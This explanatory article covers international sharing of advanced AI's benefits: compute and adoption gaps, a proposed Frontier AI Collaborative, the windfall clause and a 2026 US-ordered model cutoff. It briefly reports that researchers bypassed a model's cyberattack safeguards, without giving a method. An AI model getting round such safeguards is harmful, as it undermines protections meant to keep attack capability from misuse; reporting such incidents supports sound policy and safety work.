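# International AI benefit sharing: how the gains of advanced AI could be distributed among countries

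## What benefit sharing means and how unevenly AI is spread

International AI benefit sharing is the deliberate effort to spread the gains of advanced artificial intelligence to countries that do not build it. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose AI models, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of experts that the United Nations General Assembly set up in 2025. Most other countries use AI as customers, if they use it at all. Proposals to change this include cheap access for poorer countries, a claim on AI companies' profits, and agreements that give a country AI if it accepts limits on what it builds.

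*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) defines benefit sharing as "efforts to support and accelerate international access" to the economic or wider social gains from AI. The word "efforts" separates benefit sharing from ordinary market diffusion. A student in Nairobi gets access through diffusion if a company offers her a free chatbot to gain users, and through benefit sharing if a development agency pays for it. The distinction is not always clear in practice. The paper includes lower prices for poorer regions among its options, but notes that Netflix and Microsoft already price by region because it makes them more money. A scheme can therefore be judged by whether it gives people access sooner, or gives more people access, than commerce alone would have.

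Treaties applied the idea of benefit sharing to other resources before it was applied to AI. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea promises all countries a share in the proceeds of deep-seabed mining, and the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity gives countries a claim to part of what others earn from their genetic resources. OpenAI made "broadly distributed benefits" the first principle of its 2018 charter. Concrete proposals followed between 2023 and 2025, including the Frontier AI Collaborative (an international body that would acquire or develop advanced AI and distribute it), a workshop paper titled *Ways Forward for Global AI Benefit Sharing*, and a longer report by Dennis and colleagues.

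Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and a frontier AI state is a country that hosts their developers, chiefly the United States and China. Compute is the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI systems. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so its developer cannot take it back. Dual-use technology can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes. For example, the UN panel describes an AI model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for being unusually secure. That discovery can help defenders fix the flaw or attackers crash machines.

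### Why people want it, and what there is to share

Dennis and colleagues group the motives for benefit sharing into three. One is growth in poorer countries. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and AI could raise productivity and improve health care and schooling where they live. This motive is also defensive, because if AI gets good at cheap labour-intensive work, countries that compete on low wages could lose their advantage.

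Another motive is technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology without undue outside control. This concern is about power more than income. A government that runs its hospitals and tax office on foreign AI has little say over how that AI behaves, and the state that controls the supply can extract concessions, as oil exporters do.

Frontier AI states also have strategic reasons to share AI. Sharing can win them allies, markets for domestic companies, and help in enforcing export controls. They can also offer it in exchange for joining a safety agreement, as in bargains modelled on the 1953 Atoms for Peace programme. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 lists "shared benefits" among its principles, and Trump administration officials have promoted American AI abroad as a way to counter rivals' influence.

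Dennis and colleagues distinguish three things a country or company could share: development resources (compute, data, technical talent, knowledge of training methods), access to finished systems, and money. Resources do the most for self-determination, but they depend on each other, so chips are of limited use to a country without the engineers and electricity to run them. Access spares the recipient the cost of development but leaves control with the provider, unless the model is open-weight. Money is the most flexible, since a government can spend it on AI or on vaccines. It is also the biggest sacrifice for the giver, which is why some proposals would have AI firms commit before the profits exist. Under the windfall clause, for example, firms would promise to donate part of any enormous future profits.

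The motives for sharing can conflict within a single project. Suppose a frontier AI state offers a low-income country free cloud computing for its health ministry, on two conditions like those Dennis and colleagues warn about: the ministry must use only the provider's cloud, and the country must not develop competing models. Patients may well benefit, and the donor gets a captive customer and probably a friendlier partner in negotiations. But the recipient has given up its chance to build its own AI industry, and if the donor later withdraws, the ministry is more vulnerable than before because it depends on a service it does not control. Green technology transfers under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism had a similar problem. Many came with restrictive intellectual-property clauses that made it hard for recipient countries to adapt the technology.

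### How uneven the spread is

In its July 2026 report, the UN panel estimated that 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters was located in the United States in 2025, 15% in China and 10% in the rest of the world. These figures leave out unknown clusters and do not show who uses the machines, since a data centre in Virginia can serve a clinic in Ghana. Location is still roughly the right measure of who could train a frontier model or cut off someone else's supply of computing power. Model development follows the same pattern. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions produced 35, and institutions everywhere else produced 13.

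Use of AI is much less lopsided. The best regular source is Microsoft, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), reports the newest figures, which put the share in the second quarter of 2026 at 18.8% worldwide, 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South. The United States ranks only 21st, at 33.0%, despite its compute. Earlier figures are available for 2025 (Microsoft, 2026) and early 2026 (Microsoft, 2026).

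| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The divide is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft says, but the ratio between North and South has barely changed. Microsoft says adoption grew nearly twice as fast in the North during 2025, based on a rise of 1.8 points there and 1.0 in the South. Relative to where each group started, adoption grew by 7.9% in the North and 7.6% in the South.

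These estimates deserve some caution. Microsoft scales up anonymised usage data from its own platforms, adjusting for each country's devices and internet access. Where most people go online by phone, the estimate presumably depends more on the adjustment and less on the data. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns of thin coverage in Russia, Iran and parts of China. The measure also counts someone who asked a chatbot one question the same as someone who works with it all day. And "Global South" is a very broad group (the world average implies that it includes about four-fifths of working-age people), so the 16.2% probably hides much lower rates in the poorest countries. Microsoft's figures do not break adoption down by income group, but *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which developed the measure across 147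 economies, found a strong correlation between AI use and GDP.

Internet access is much lower in the poorest countries. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, estimates that 93% of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income countries (ITU 2026). Two billion people worldwide remain offline. In low-income countries, only 57% of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone, and 5G networks reach 4% of the population, compared with 86% in high-income countries. ITU revises its estimates as new national data arrive, and it recently raised its 2025 count of people online from 6.0 to 6.1 billion, but no plausible revision would close these gaps.

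The UN panel concludes that the AI divide is about more than access. Its members, 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, will publish their first comprehensive report in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). In its preliminary report, the panel notes that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, have no role in the major AI governance discussions. It also warns that most studies of AI's economic effects cover rich countries, large firms and formal jobs. Claims about what AI will do for a market trader in Lagos, for example, therefore have very little evidence behind them.

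### Would markets do it anyway?

Deliberate efforts to share AI's benefits may be unnecessary. Dennis and colleagues take this possibility seriously, and there is a decent case for it. People don't need to train a frontier model to benefit from one, and the price of using a model of given ability has fallen quickly. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 2, hundreds of millions of times in all. The UN panel puts weekly users of conversational AI at over a billion. That figure relies on companies' reports about their own products, and no published count corrects for people who use several, but Microsoft's estimate of 18.8% of the world's working-age population also comes to about a billion people.

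The adoption data also support this side of the argument. If use in the Global South kept growing at its recent pace, it would reach the North's present level in about three years. This extrapolation is crude, but a three-year lag would be short compared with the lags for electricity and the telephone.

The first problem with the objection is affordability. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, or $240 a year. The World Bank classed a country as low-income if its average income was at most $1,145 a year. A subscription would take about 21% of the average income in a country at that limit, and 42% in a country with half that income.

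A budget plan at, say, $5 a month would cost $60 a year, or about 5% of the same $1,145. Free plans limit use. With either plan, the user still has to pay to get online. ITU puts the median price of a basic mobile data package in the least developed countries (a UN category that overlaps heavily with the low-income group) at 6.1% of average income, three times the usual affordability target of 2%. On $1,145, that comes to about $70 a year, so the connection costs more than a budget or free chatbot plan, and price cuts by AI companies don't make it cheaper.

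Local software developers are charged differently because they pay by volume. Dennis and colleagues priced a moderate month's use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, at $18, which was about 9% of monthly GDP per head in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices per unit of text were already dropping fast, so this is probably the most outdated part of the affordability case. Open-weight models remove the fee, but someone must still pay for the compute to run them.

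Even free access to AI would not guarantee that countries benefit from it. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak electricity supply, poor data and a shortage of skills among the obstacles to turning access into productivity and jobs. In one example from the UN panel, AI has helped screen over 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, a cause of preventable blindness, and it saved patients' sight because an existing care network made sure they were treated afterwards. Another example is a 2025 randomised trial with nearly a thousand secondary students in Türkiye. An ordinary chatbot, of the kind the market already supplies, raised scores in maths practice by 48%, but the students who had relied on it did worse when tested later. A version that gave guided hints raised practice scores by 127% and reduced the later harm.

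The strength of the redundancy objection therefore depends on the motive for sharing. Markets mostly supply capable assistants to people who are already online and want them, so a subsidy might just pay companies for customers they would have won anyway. Markets have so far been slow to reach the 68% of people in low-income countries who are offline. The objection hardly applies when the motive is self-determination, because more customers for foreign AI do not give a country compute or a say in how the systems work.

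It also assumes that the best models are for sale. In April 2026 developers withheld their strongest models for finding software flaws from general release and gave access only to selected organisations, because attackers could use the same abilities. A hospital or bank outside that group could not buy access. The UN panel expects national security concerns to restrict the most powerful models in future too.

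## The Frontier AI Collaborative and access for the Global South

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed a Frontier AI Collaborative, an international public-private partnership that would buy AI on behalf of societies that AI companies are slow to serve. Four of the eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, both likely suppliers, and a fifth was an OpenAI contractor. Those ties are a reason to read the proposal with some care, though the authors were unsure whether the Collaborative would work.

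### How the Collaborative would work

The money would come from member states and international development programmes. Ho and colleagues give no budget figure and no formula for dividing the cost. The Collaborative could spend the money on access to frontier developers' existing models, on paying those developers to make something new, or on building systems itself. Building them itself is the expensive option. Google spent $191 million on compute alone to train Gemini Ultra, a 2023 model, according to Dennis and colleagues. Ho and colleagues therefore lean towards using companies' existing technology and staff.

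"International Institutions for Advanced AI" argues that commercial AI will probably suit many societies badly, because it may work poorly in the local language, reflect foreign values or cost too much. Companies also tend to refuse outsiders deep access to a model, because a customer with deep access can imitate it. Without that access, local developers may be unable to adapt the model to their needs. The Collaborative would negotiate over these problems, then work with local businesses, charities and governments to adapt the systems, set prices that poorer users can afford, and pay for some of the education and infrastructure needed to use them.

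The Frontier AI Collaborative is modeled partly on Gavi, the alliance that buys vaccines for low-income countries. Gavi negotiates bulk contracts for many countries that have little bargaining power alone, and manufacturers accept lower prices in return for large, predictable orders. It also uses advance market commitments for products that companies could develop but don't expect to sell at a profit. Donors promise to buy a set quantity at a set price, but only if a product meets a stated standard.

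Suppose clinics in northern Nigeria need an AI assistant that can discuss a child's symptoms in Hausa over a poor phone line, but no company builds one because the clinics can't pay. The Collaborative could commit to paying $2 for each of the first 10 million consultations, to any company whose system passes a test that the health ministry has approved. In return, the company would have to charge no more than 10 cents a consultation afterwards. The donors would pay at most $20 million, and the company would bear the risk of failure.

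Vaccines are an imperfect guide, though. Unlike a vaccination, an AI service works only while someone keeps running it. The price of a given level of AI ability has also fallen so quickly that a five-year contract at today's price would probably be a bad deal by the second year. The Collaborative would need short contracts or a price that falls with the market price.

### Would the money do more elsewhere?

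Ho and colleagues doubt that access alone would help poor countries much. They argue that the Collaborative would also have to learn what its members need, build skills and infrastructure, and help local companies use the technology. This could be expensive. Dennis and colleagues cite a study of sub-Saharan Africa in which 47% of urban residents but only 12% of rural residents had internet access. A Hausa assistant that needs the internet would be unavailable in many of the clinics with the fewest doctors.

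Existing agencies already lay cables and train nurses, so the Collaborative has to do something better than they do. Ho and colleagues leave open whether it could compete with other development initiatives, and don't compare them. The answer depends heavily on how much AI is worth to a poor economy, and official estimates differ widely. *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dunya News, cites two. The World Bank says AI could bring a century's worth of development within a decade if countries fix their gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates that AI could add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over the next decade, under the right conditions.

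Four per cent over ten years is roughly 0.4% a year. That gain would be valuable, but it comes from AI as a whole, and most of it might arrive without a Collaborative. If the IMF's estimate is more accurate, a donor with $100 million has good reason to consider vaccines and power lines first. The case for a Collaborative is stronger for narrow products like the Hausa assistant, which a buyer can test and no company would otherwise build.

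### The second aim and the dual-use problem

Besides helping neglected populations, Ho and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that the Collaborative could give a broad coalition of countries legitimate access to powerful AI. Each state might be less afraid of falling behind in an AI race if a neutral coalition had strong systems of its own. Members could use the systems to repair security flaws in critical infrastructure, detect disinformation campaigns and study coming threats. Access could also be a reward for countries that accept safety rules.

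The two aims call for different systems. A clinic assistant can run on a modest model, but a coalition that wants to defend its power grid needs something close to the best available, which would be just as useful to an attacker. Ho and colleagues expect the systems most useful for protection to carry an exceptional risk of misuse. Once a model is widely used, people may imitate it from its outputs or steal its parameters. To reduce these risks, Ho and colleagues propose tight security, limits on where the model's parameters can go, and the exclusion of states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes. But each exclusion narrows the coalition, and a coalition of a few friendly states is much like an ordinary alliance.

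Developers have since found a partial solution to this problem. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards against cyberattack work and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security. A Collaborative that served clinics could buy a model like Fable 5 and lose very little. The safeguards do block some harmless requests, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to tricks that bypass them.

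The split helps the coalition much less, because a national cybersecurity agency in Accra would want Mythos. At present, it is mostly the US government that decides whether such an agency counts as trusted. Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026) reported in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* that the leaders of seven rich democracies had discussed access to American frontier models for a limited number of partners. This resembles the second aim of Ho and colleagues, but with a much smaller coalition.

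### What the provider can take back

A Collaborative could provide cloud credits, which pay for time on someone else's chips, or a shared compute pool, which is a set of machines that several states fund together, much as European states fund the particle physics laboratory CERN. It could also offer open-weight models or structured access, which means using a model through a channel its provider controls, such as a chatbot or a programming interface.

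| Form | What the recipient can do | What the provider can withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud credits | Train, adapt or run models of its choice on rented chips | The credits and the machines, but not models the recipient has copied elsewhere |
| Shared compute pool | The same, subject to the pool's rules and waiting list | Future time on the machines, if the pool's members or the host country decide so |
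| Structured access | Use the model, build applications on it and sometimes adapt it | The model, and with it every application that depends on it |
| Open weights | Run, study and modify the model without asking anyone | Future versions only |

A country that receives open weights still has to find the chips and engineers to run the model. Cloud credits avoid the cost of buying hardware. Experienced engineers can use them to rent bare computing power and do what they like with it, while beginners may do better with a ready-made platform that leaves them less choice. Shared pools of computing power could give poorer countries a vote on who gets machine time. Dennis and colleagues find that public schemes of this kind are so far mostly in rich places, such as the United States, Britain and the European Union.

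Dennis and colleagues count it as an advantage of cloud compute that a provider can grant, adjust or withdraw it as needed. A health ministry that runs on the service could therefore lose it, but withdrawing access is also the only way a provider can stop a criminal who has passed its checks. Easing either the dependence problem or the dual-use problem makes the other worse, and no row of the table solves both. A sensible rule would be to share openly whatever is safe to lose control of and keep the rest behind structured access, though recipients would then be most dependent on providers for the strongest models.

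### What exists in 2026

No existing body does the Collaborative's whole job, though the United Nations is probably closest in spirit. In July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres said that more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a UN-supported network on AI capacity-building, and that he would soon present recommendations for a Global Fund for AI, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). Both efforts are at an early stage. The centres have only been nominated, and the fund would still need pledges after the recommendations are presented. The UN has been looking for money for some time. World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) mentions an earlier report by the Secretary-General on ways to finance capacity-building, which covered only voluntary options.

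China has its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is headquartered in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). The founding members include Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Serbia, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The agreement is diplomatic progress and includes many countries in the Global South, but it does not itself provide any compute. *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a single-sentence report by China's state news agency, Xinhua, does not mention a budget.

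The United States has mostly offered sales. In July 2025 an executive order created the American AI Exports Program, through which the government promotes packages of American chips, cloud services and models that companies sell abroad. Federal loans can make these packages easier to buy. The earlier Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI was closer to benefit sharing. Through it, the State Department and eight technology companies pledged a combined $100 million in 2024 for capacity-building and wider access in developing countries. That is about half of Google's compute bill for Gemini Ultra, and less than two cents for each person in low- and middle-income countries.

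India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Much of the discussion was about a coalition of middle powers and "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country controls itself (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). At the summit, India joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains, and the Bengaluru company Sarvam released two open-source models. India's national AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has deployed around 38,000 AI chips, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. Those chips are the clearest example in these programmes of compute that was actually delivered, and India paid for them itself.

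### The demand for a say, and for capacity at home

Many governments in the Global South want more than cheap access. At a UN Security Council session in September 2026, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, objected to developing countries becoming "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". She also said they should not have to accept standards they had too little part in writing. Khalilur Rahman, the foreign minister of Bangladesh, said the number of delegations raising AI at the UN had grown from five in 2022 to 128 in 2026.

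Influence over AI rules and ownership of AI infrastructure are separate demands. A country could get a vote on international AI standards and still own no chips, or build a national data centre and have no influence on the rules. The Collaborative might meet either demand, depending on details that Ho and colleagues leave open. They want it to be legitimately governed and to consult the governments it serves, but they don't settle who would sit on its board or whether voting power would depend on contributions. If the largest donors control the board, Congo might pay less for AI but would still be using technology designed elsewhere.

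Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that "sharing" may itself reproduce dependency, because the party that shares decides what to give, to whom and for how long. They point to global health, where poorer countries have supplied genetic resources to researchers in the Global North but have usually not received the resulting benefits, such as pandemic-related products. They also expect rivalry between the United States and China to turn AI sharing into a contest for influence in which recipients have to pick a side.

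Wiaterek and Snoeij propose that countries bargain instead. India, for example, is OpenAI's second-largest market, and they suggest that it could use that position to demand both frontier models and the means to develop its own. This seems right about India but less helpful for Chad, which has no comparable market to withhold. They hope that regional alliances could help smaller countries, but they leave the details to further research. They also give little weight to an advantage of rivalry, which is that a government with offers from both Washington and Beijing can use each offer to seek better terms from the other.

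### The June 2026 cut-off

Dependence on foreign AI was a mostly theoretical worry until 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, wherever they were. The order even covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

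Users abroad lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. It returned worldwide on 1 July, after the US government lifted its controls. At that point, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to US-based organisations with government approval, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Foreign partners in Anthropic's security programme had to wait while the company negotiated on their behalf.

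The immediate damage was probably small. Fable 5 had been out for three days when the order came, and Anthropic's other models kept working. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had suddenly lost access, but few of them can have come to rely on the model so soon. The episode is also weak evidence of coercion, meaning the use of access to push another government into a policy. A report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards prompted the order, and there is no public account of a demand on any foreign government.

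The cutoff is much stronger as evidence of dependence. The US government cut off an American model worldwide within hours, without consulting the countries affected, over a risk that Anthropic considered minor. Anthropic found in tests that several weaker models could spot the same software flaws. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but even if the government was right about the danger, a foreign hospital had no way to contest the decision. The government could use the same power in a trade dispute.

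A better contract would not have protected a Collaborative from the order, because export controls override contracts. It could have protected its users by buying from companies in more than one country, or by keeping an open-weight model ready on its own servers. Building its own frontier model would give it more independence, but only if no single government could block its access to the chips and data centres.

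Most countries cannot build full national AI capacity. After the cut-off, the Indian investor Mohandas Pai proposed a sovereign AI fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion) a year. That is at least four times the entire budget of the IndiaAI Mission, about $1.25 billion. For a country of 20 million people at the World Bank's low-income limit, even the Mission's budget would be more than 5% of annual national income. India, after spending on this scale, still has no model close to Fable 5.

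Open-weight models are the cheaper option. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the Indian software company Zoho, argued that India should adopt smaller and open models, including Chinese ones. Once a model is on a server in India, no government can recall it. India would still depend on foreign developers for the next version and on foreign chips to run it, but a delayed upgrade would be much less disruptive than losing the service. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, made a related point about Europe. If smaller models are only a few percentage points worse, she argued, closing the gap may not be worth a race.

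That argument seems sound for most public services. A tax office could use the best foreign model it can afford and switch to an open one if it loses access, as long as it has tested the switch beforehand and can pay for the chips. The argument is weaker for cyber defence, where an attacker with a better model may win. It also doesn't address Wagner's complaint about standards, because downloading a model doesn't give a country any part in writing the rules for it.

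## Sharing profits through the windfall clause and international funds

Cheap access to a model gives a country no share of what the model's developer earns. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) gives the most detailed plan for sharing those earnings. An AI firm would sign a binding contract now to donate part of its profits if they ever became enormous. OpenAI helped fund the report, and the report's lead author listed an OpenAI email address.

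### How the clause would work

Any organisation that builds or uses AI capable of earning such profits could sign, though O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on private companies. A signatory's payment depends on its yearly profit before tax as a share of gross world product, the world economy's yearly output. Because the payment is tied to the size of the economy, ordinary growth and inflation don't trigger it. The rates rise in brackets, as with income tax, and each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket. O'Keefe and colleagues offer these rates as an illustration and treat profits above 1% of gross world product as a windfall.

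| Profit as a share of gross world product | Rate | Report's example: $5 trillion profit, $268 trillion economy | Illustration: NVIDIA, $310 billion profit, $126.3 trillion economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $0 on the first $268 billion | $0 on the first $126.3 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24.12 billion on the next $2.412 trillion | $1.8 billion on the remaining $183.7 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $464 billion on the remaining $2.32 trillion | Not reached |
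| Above 10% | 50% | Not reached | Not reached |
| Total owed | | $488.12 billion | $1.8 billion |

In the report's example, which is set in 2060 and uses 2010 dollars, an imaginary company gives away just under 10% of its profit. The top bracket is close to hypothetical, because a company with a 20% profit margin would need sales equal to half of world output to reach it.

The last column is an illustration, since NVIDIA has not signed a windfall clause. NVIDIA reported operating income of $77.5 billion for the quarter ending 25 October 2026. Four such quarters would total $310 billion, or about 0.25% of the world output that the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projects for the year. Operating income excludes interest and investment gains, so it only approximates profit before tax. But NVIDIA's operating income for the last two quarters was $141.2 billion, already above the threshold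 for a full year.

When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, only the oil company Saudi Aramco was above that threshold, and Apple's profits were about 0.06% of gross world product. NVIDIA's profits would have to roughly quadruple to reach the 20% bracket. Its operating income more than doubled in the past year, so two more years like that would be enough. Few companies of this size keep up such growth, but a windfall now looks possible before 2060. Because NVIDIA earns most of its money from chips, a contract written for companies that develop AI models could miss the supplier that makes the largest profits.

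The firm would pay organisations called distributors, which would be the other party to the contract and could sue if the firm didn't pay. The report outlines three possible distributors. A Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would employ experts to give grants to the most cost-effective projects, perhaps with a rule against experts approving grants that mainly benefit their own country. A Windfall Trust would make every living person an equal beneficiary. An AI for Good Fund would pay specialist teams to apply AI to problems such as disease and poor infrastructure.

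The choice matters a great deal to poor countries. An equal split of $488 billion among ten billion people would give each person about $49 per year, which would matter much more in Malawi than in Switzerland. The expert fund could spend nearly all of the money in the poorest countries, but O'Keefe and colleagues expect residents of other countries to object to getting nothing. They suggest that giving every country a fixed sum might be necessary to win political support.

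### Why a company would have to sign early

Signing the clause has a low expected cost only while a windfall looks unlikely, and O'Keefe and colleagues base their legal argument on this. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors may give company money to charity if they reasonably believe that it serves the company. Courts use the tax deduction limit for corporate donations, 10% of taxable income, as a rough guide to what is reasonable. A payment under the clause would exceed 10% of profit once profits passed about 1.9% of gross world product. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing, which is the size of the payment multiplied by the chance that it comes due.

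Proponents of the windfall clause compare it to stock options. In 2005 Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options when investors had recently valued the whole company at $100 million. He made more than $5.3 billion before tax when he exercised them in 2012 and 2013. That would have been absurd pay for the head of a $100 million company, but nobody knew in 2005 what the options would be worth. The analogy works for the clause's cost to the company but is weaker on what the company gets in return. Options reward an executive for raising the share price, while a windfall clause brings goodwill, easier recruitment and perhaps some protection against expropriation, which are much harder to show.

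To estimate the expected cost, the report assumes a 1% chance that the firm earns $5 trillion in 2060 and then owes $488.12 billion every year forever. It discounts these payments to 2019 at 10% a year, which values them at $64.9 billion, or $649 million after multiplying by the 1% chance. A shorter paper with the same title, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), gives the same figures. By comparison, Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave about $414 million in the same dollars.

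The $64.9 billion figure is wrong because the formula in the full report multiplies each payment by 0.9 for every year of delay. Discounting at 10% means dividing by 1.1, or multiplying by about 0.909, and the difference compounds over 41 or more years. The correct value is about $108 billion if the first payment comes in 2060, or $98 billion if it comes a year later. The expected cost is then roughly $1 billion, about 2.5 times Gilead's donations instead of 1.6 times.

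A very large company can still afford $1 billion, so the legal argument still holds after the correction. It depends much more on how likely the payments are and when they would start. If the same payments had a 10% chance of happening and started ten years after signing, their expected cost would be about $207 billion, which directors would have trouble defending as ordinary corporate giving. A company therefore has less reason to sign, and a weaker legal case for signing, when a windfall looks likely or near. Once a company has signed, though, its shareholders would normally have only three years to challenge the contract in Delaware.

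### Could sharing the prize make AI development safer?

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines whether the clause could make AI development safer, a possible benefit separate from reducing poverty. It adds the clause to Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's 2016 model of an AI race. Each firm has a capability, meaning how fast it can develop powerful AI, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is capability minus safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that leaves every firm with nothing.

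Enmity, *e*, measures how much a firm hates losing. At 0, the firm is just as happy if a rival wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as disaster. When the firms know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A small lead or strong enmity therefore means less safety.

The clause makes losing less bad for firms, because the winner gives part of the prize to causes that the losers also value to some extent. If the winner donates a share *t* of the prize, and a donated dollar is worth a fraction *d* less to firms than a dollar they keep, enmity falls from *e* to *e*(1 − *t*)/(1 − *td*). Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. Without a clause, the leader's safety is 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster. If firms pledge half the prize to causes they value at 80 cents on the dollar,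 enmity falls to 0.28 and the chance of disaster to 28%. The winner also gains. The prize is worth 10% less to it, but its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65 because disaster is less likely.

This result depends heavily on firms caring where the donations go. If a donated dollar is worth nothing to them (*d* = 1), enmity stays the same in the formula, and the clause costs the winner money without making anyone safer. In the paper's standard case with two firms, both do better by pledging the entire windfall only if they value a donated dollar at least about 60% as much as a dollar they keep. Some founders might value donations that highly, but a pension fund that owns the shares seems unlikely to. This threshold falls as more firms compete, because the race becomes more dangerous and avoiding disaster is worth more.

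A firm benefits from a safer race whether or not it has signed a windfall clause, so it may prefer to let others sign. To address this, Bova and colleagues suggest a contract that takes effect only once every competitor has joined. But there are serious developers in both the United States and China, and a single refusal would keep it from taking effect.

The clause also has to be credible, because firms might sign while nobody knows who is ahead, then want to leave when they find out. In the model, they usually still prefer the clause to having none, although the leader would like a weaker one. A leader so far ahead that it would be fully safe even without the clause gains nothing from it. Holding the winner to the clause is harder after the race, when it has already benefited from everyone's caution and only loses by paying. Only the courts can then enforce the contract, and O'Keefe and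 colleagues worry that such a rich company could bribe or threaten the people meant to enforce it.

### Taxes, evasion and investors

If AI profits become that large, governments could tax them. O'Keefe and colleagues largely accept this. Taxes have more democratic legitimacy, governments are better at collecting revenue, and a private contract can't stop a state from taxing a company. Their best reply is that a tax on an American company pays for American public services, and poor countries have no claim on that money. They would let a well-designed global tax replace the clause, but not a poorly designed national tax.

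This seems like a good reason to want the clause, but it also shows how the clause could fail. The host government can tax the windfall first, and its voters may not like hundreds of billions of dollars going abroad while they are losing jobs. Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, faced a smaller version of this problem. It made so much from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb that it feared nationalisation, and in 1946 it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor turned it down because he didn't want to draw attention to the profits.

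O'Keefe and colleagues have good answers to the simplest forms of evasion. The contract can count the profits of subsidiaries, wherever they are. American companies can pay dividends only from what is left after their debts, including those under the clause. Selling the AI to a firm that hasn't signed doesn't avoid the clause either, because the sale price counts as profit. Suppose the technology is worth $3 trillion and the clause would take two-thirds of the profit. Shareholders would keep $1 trillion if the firm kept the technology, but only $667 billion if it sold it for $2 trillion.

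Other ways to avoid paying are harder to prevent. A company can delay profits for years by spending heavily on research or cutting prices. Its best researchers can also leave and start a company that hasn't signed the clause. The authors don't claim to have closed every loophole.

Investors are the bigger obstacle. A company that has promised away part of its windfall offers lower returns than a rival that hasn't, so it may pay more for capital and lose to that rival. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying distributors in shares and letting the company sell new investors a class of shares with first claim on the windfall. That would help the company raise money, but each new round could put more investors ahead of the distributors. The legal argument depends on the promise costing almost nothing in expectation, in which case investors should hardly care about it. If they do care, directors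 will find it harder to argue that the cost is low.

### What became of the idea

No major AI company has announced signing a windfall clause. The nearest thing was OpenAI's profit cap, which limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in. Any profit above the cap would go to OpenAI's nonprofit, whose mission was to benefit humanity, but nothing gave people outside the United States a fixed share.

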